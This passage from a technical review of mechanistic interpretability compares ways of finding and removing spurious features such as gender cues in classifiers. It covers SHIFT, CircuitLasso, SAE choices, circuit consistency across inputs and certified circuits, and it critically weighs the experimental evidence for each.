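After retraining, CircuitLasso is about one point ahead of SHIFT on profession in each model. Yin and colleagues claim only that the two are comparable, which seems right. The SHIFT figures for Pythia-70M are probably not from a new run, because they are identical to those Marks and colleagues published even though the number of latents differs. There is also reason for some caution about the worst-group column. CircuitLasso's gender accuracy in Pythia-70M was 50.1%. If the researchers measured this as in the original experiment, its worst group can't have scored below 80%.

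Surprisingly, the linear probe beat SHIFT and CircuitLasso by 13 to 18 points on profession in both Gemma models when neither method had a retrained classifier. CircuitLasso also starts from a sparse linear classifier on SAE latents, so the two should start at a similar accuracy, and ablating gender should then improve CircuitLasso's. Yin and colleagues don't explain the difference. The probe may have happened to select latents for profession, since Karvonen and colleagues had found that probes on Gemma-2-2B tend to rely on profession more than on gender. Whatever the reason, someone who had tried the plain probe first would have had less bias to remove.

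CircuitLasso selected slightly fewer latents than SHIFT and ran seven to eight times as fast. The times below exclude retraining.

| Method | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHIFT | 49 latents, 258 s | 65 latents, 371 s | 71 latents, 908 s |
| CircuitLasso | 41 latents, 37 s | 55 latents, 47 s | 59 latents, 107 s |

These figures also leave out the time a person spends interpreting latents. If reading one latent takes a minute, SHIFT requires 49 minutes of reading for Pythia-70M and CircuitLasso requires 41, while the faster search saves less than four minutes. The search adds little to the total time at this scale, as long as somebody else has already trained the SAEs.

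### One good SAE instead of many

Karvonen and colleagues provide better evidence that a graph isn't needed for the biographies in an experiment that varied the SAEs. A single TopK SAE at layer 4, where the probe is, did slightly better (90% on profession) than 16 standard ReLU SAEs spread from the embeddings to that layer (88%).

This comparison changes both the type of SAE and the number of locations. With the standard design, using fewer locations did hurt, and the residual-stream SAEs of layers 3 and 4 alone reached only 79%. The TopK result shows that most of the gender and profession signal is still separable at layer 4, because no SAE there could have removed one feature and kept the other if the model had merged them. The standard SAEs had therefore probably failed to separate features that were still separate in the model. Someone who had tried only the standard SAEs at these two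 layers might have wrongly concluded that the features merge by layer 4 and have to be separated upstream.

This suggests trying a better dictionary at the classifier's layer before building a graph. Doing so also takes much less compute, since Karvonen and colleagues trained each SAE on a tenth of the text that Marks and colleagues had used. The single SAE was evaluated by the classifier's accuracy, so the later audit's doubts about using SCR to rank SAEs don't weaken the result much. But the result comes from one task in one small model, and a 2-point lead over the full set of standard SAEs could be noise.

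### The comparison that is missing

To show that a graph finds more than probe attribution, someone would have to run both on the same classifier, with a spurious feature known in advance. Such comparisons are hard to find. Kim and colleagues used graphs to find latents such as the one for graffiti on freight cars, but did not compare the graphs with a ranking of the last layer's latents.

*Attribution Graphs and Causal Probing for Mechanistic Discovery and Bias Repair* (2025) describes a model that confuses race with lighting in photographs of faces. In the graph, an edge runs straight from early texture detectors to the demographic output, bypassing the units for facial geometry. The paper reports that such shortcuts have an average causal effect above 0.34, compared with less than 0.05 for other channels. Grad-CAM++, a heatmap method, does not reveal them, according to the paper. After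 a repair step that weakened these edges by about 65%, the disparity between subgroups fell by 41%.

This may well be an improvement over heatmaps, which mark regions of an image and so can't separate skin from the light falling on it, since both occupy the same pixels. But a ranking of internal units might also have put the texture detectors near the top. In that case, the graph's edges would have added only the detectors' route to the output. The comparison with Grad-CAM++, a heatmap method, can't show whether a ranking would have found the detectors.

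A suitable experiment would plant a cue that meets one of the conditions above, such as one the model computes from two separate parts of a text. It would compare a ranking of latents at the probe's layer, a ranking of latents from all layers without edges, and the full graph. Judges would read the same number of latents in each case, without knowing the cue, and would also examine a control classifier that does not use the cue. The ranking without edges is the important comparison because, without it, the graph's success could be due entirely to having SAEs in more places.

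### Whether a graph describes more than one prompt

Someone who finds a suspicious latent in the graph for one biography needs to know whether it matters for other biographies. Li and Subramani (2026) measured how consistent circuits are across inputs in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*. They tested five language models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks, such as addition and multiple-choice science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the 10% of units with the highest estimated effects as that example's circuit. The task circuit contained the units that appeared in at least half of these circuits.

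The task circuit covered a median of 88.6% of an example's circuit when the units were whole attention heads and MLP blocks, but 3.9% when they were individual neurons. These figures are for integrated gradients, and RelP gave a similar contrast.

*Specificity* is how much more accuracy on a task drops when its own circuit is removed than when another task's circuit is removed. For circuits of heads and MLP blocks, the difference was only 0.7 percentage points, because the circuits of unrelated tasks consisted largely of the same MLP blocks. For circuits of neurons, it was 29.4 points. Li and Subramani repeated the experiment with SAE latents in Gemma-2-2B and found them about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across its examples.

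Most latents in one prompt's graph may therefore be absent from the next prompt's graph. This is a reason to average over a dataset, as feature circuits do, or to build many graphs and count how often each latent occurs. A cue that biases a classifier on most texts should recur more often than a detail of one biography. This filter is plausible but untested, because none of the six tasks had a planted spurious feature. It could also miss a cue split over many latents that each fire on a few texts.

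The scoring method also affects the result, and in one comparison it changed the circuit more than the task did. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of shared units divided by the number of units in either circuit. For heads and MLP blocks, the circuits found by integrated gradients and RelP on the same task overlapped by only 0.23, while the integrated-gradient circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56.

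Benchmark rankings don't resolve this. *Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) trains a mask to learn which units to keep, varying the number allowed at each training step. This produces one ranking of units that can be used for circuits of every size. The method leads the circuit part of the MIB benchmark with a score of 5.6, against 1.95 for the runner-up. The score is roughly the average faithfulness over circuit sizes, so 5.6 means that the circuits prefer the right answer much more strongly than the full model does. Arora and colleagues acknowledge this flaw in the metric and add a second one, based on how often the circuit gets the answer right.

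Differences between two graphs can also be misleading. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) gave Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters a simple copying task, in which a model that has seen a sequence such as A B C D has to continue a later A B C with D. They searched for circuits separately on common and rare tokens, with three searches for each of four frequency bands and a mixed control. The 75 circuits looked specialised, but edges found only for one band also improved performance on the others. In the models above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Repeated searches within the same band also gave different edges. The tests did find a difference in small transformers trained to follow two separate rules, which shows that they can detect a real one.

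If a graph built from biographies of men differs from one built from biographies of women, that is weak evidence that the classifier treats men and women differently. Running each circuit on both groups would be a better test.

The same experiments show that a good faithfulness score can be weak evidence about a circuit's edges. Keeping every outgoing connection of the selected units, instead of only the selected connections, raised a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. Marks and colleagues also left unselected edges in place when they tested feature circuits. The size of the effect may differ for latents, since these accuracy gains were measured on circuits of attention heads and MLP blocks.

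### Certified circuits

If swapping a few examples changes a circuit, one response is to keep only the parts that don't change. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz et al., 2026) does this for any search method. It draws 1,000 random subsamples of the examples and runs the search on each. By default, each example has a 60% chance of being left out of a given subsample. A unit enters the circuit only if more than 95% of the searches select it, with an allowance for sampling error.

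The guarantee follows from the subsampling. Suppose that someone replaces one image in the dataset. In 60% of subsamples that image is missing anyway, so the search gives the same result as before. The replacement can therefore change a unit's share of the votes by at most 40 points, from 95% to 55%, which is still a majority. In general, with deletion probability $p$ and voting threshold $\tau$, the guarantee covers

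$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p} \right\rfloor$$

changes to the dataset. The default values give $r = 1$. To cover five changes with the same threshold, each subsample would have to leave out about 89% of the examples, which is feasible only for large datasets. Because the searches can share most of their computation, certification takes only about 2.4 times as long as a single search.

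Anani and colleagues built circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in the image network ResNet-101 and tested them on ordinary and shifted images. The table shows how often the network recognised the class when only the circuit's neurons were active, using the best circuit size in each case.

| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% | 95% |
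| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% | 94% |

The certified circuits were also smaller, with 27 to 42% of the neurons instead of 40 to 70%. In the circuit for digital watches, the neurons that certification kept responded to watch faces and dials, while many of those it dropped responded to hands and wrists, which seem to be a spurious feature.

But the accuracy in the table is less informative than it seems, because each circuit is tested only on images of its own class. A crocodile circuit that predicted "crocodile" for every image would score 100%. This probably explains how a circuit can reach 94% on images of which the full network classifies only 7% correctly. A fairer test would include images of other classes, especially ones that contain the spurious feature, such as a bare wrist.

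Stability also does not guarantee relevance. The method can remove cues that are common but not universal in the examples. Hands, for instance, appear in only some photographs of watches, so their neurons win some votes and lose others. The hardest cases for SHIFT are cues that are always present. In an ambiguous set, nearly every nurse's biography contains female pronouns, so almost any subsample would lead the search to the pronoun latents, and certification would keep them. A person would still have to judge the certified latents.

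The language experiments used only GPT-2 small, which has about 124 million parameters. On three tasks, certified circuits matched the accuracy of ordinary circuits while using 38 to 75% fewer edges. On reworded or otherwise shifted prompts, the largest gain was from 85% to 91%.

Gemma-2-9B, the largest model in the biography experiments, is also small by current standards. Larger models may compute more of their cues in several steps, which would make graphs more useful, but analyzing these models also requires larger dictionaries in more layers. The biographies may be too easy to measure any benefit. Inspecting latents with CircuitLasso and retraining the classifier raised profession accuracy over the plain probe on SAE latents by 10 points in Pythia-70M, 5 in Gemma-2-2B and 2 in Gemma-2-9B.
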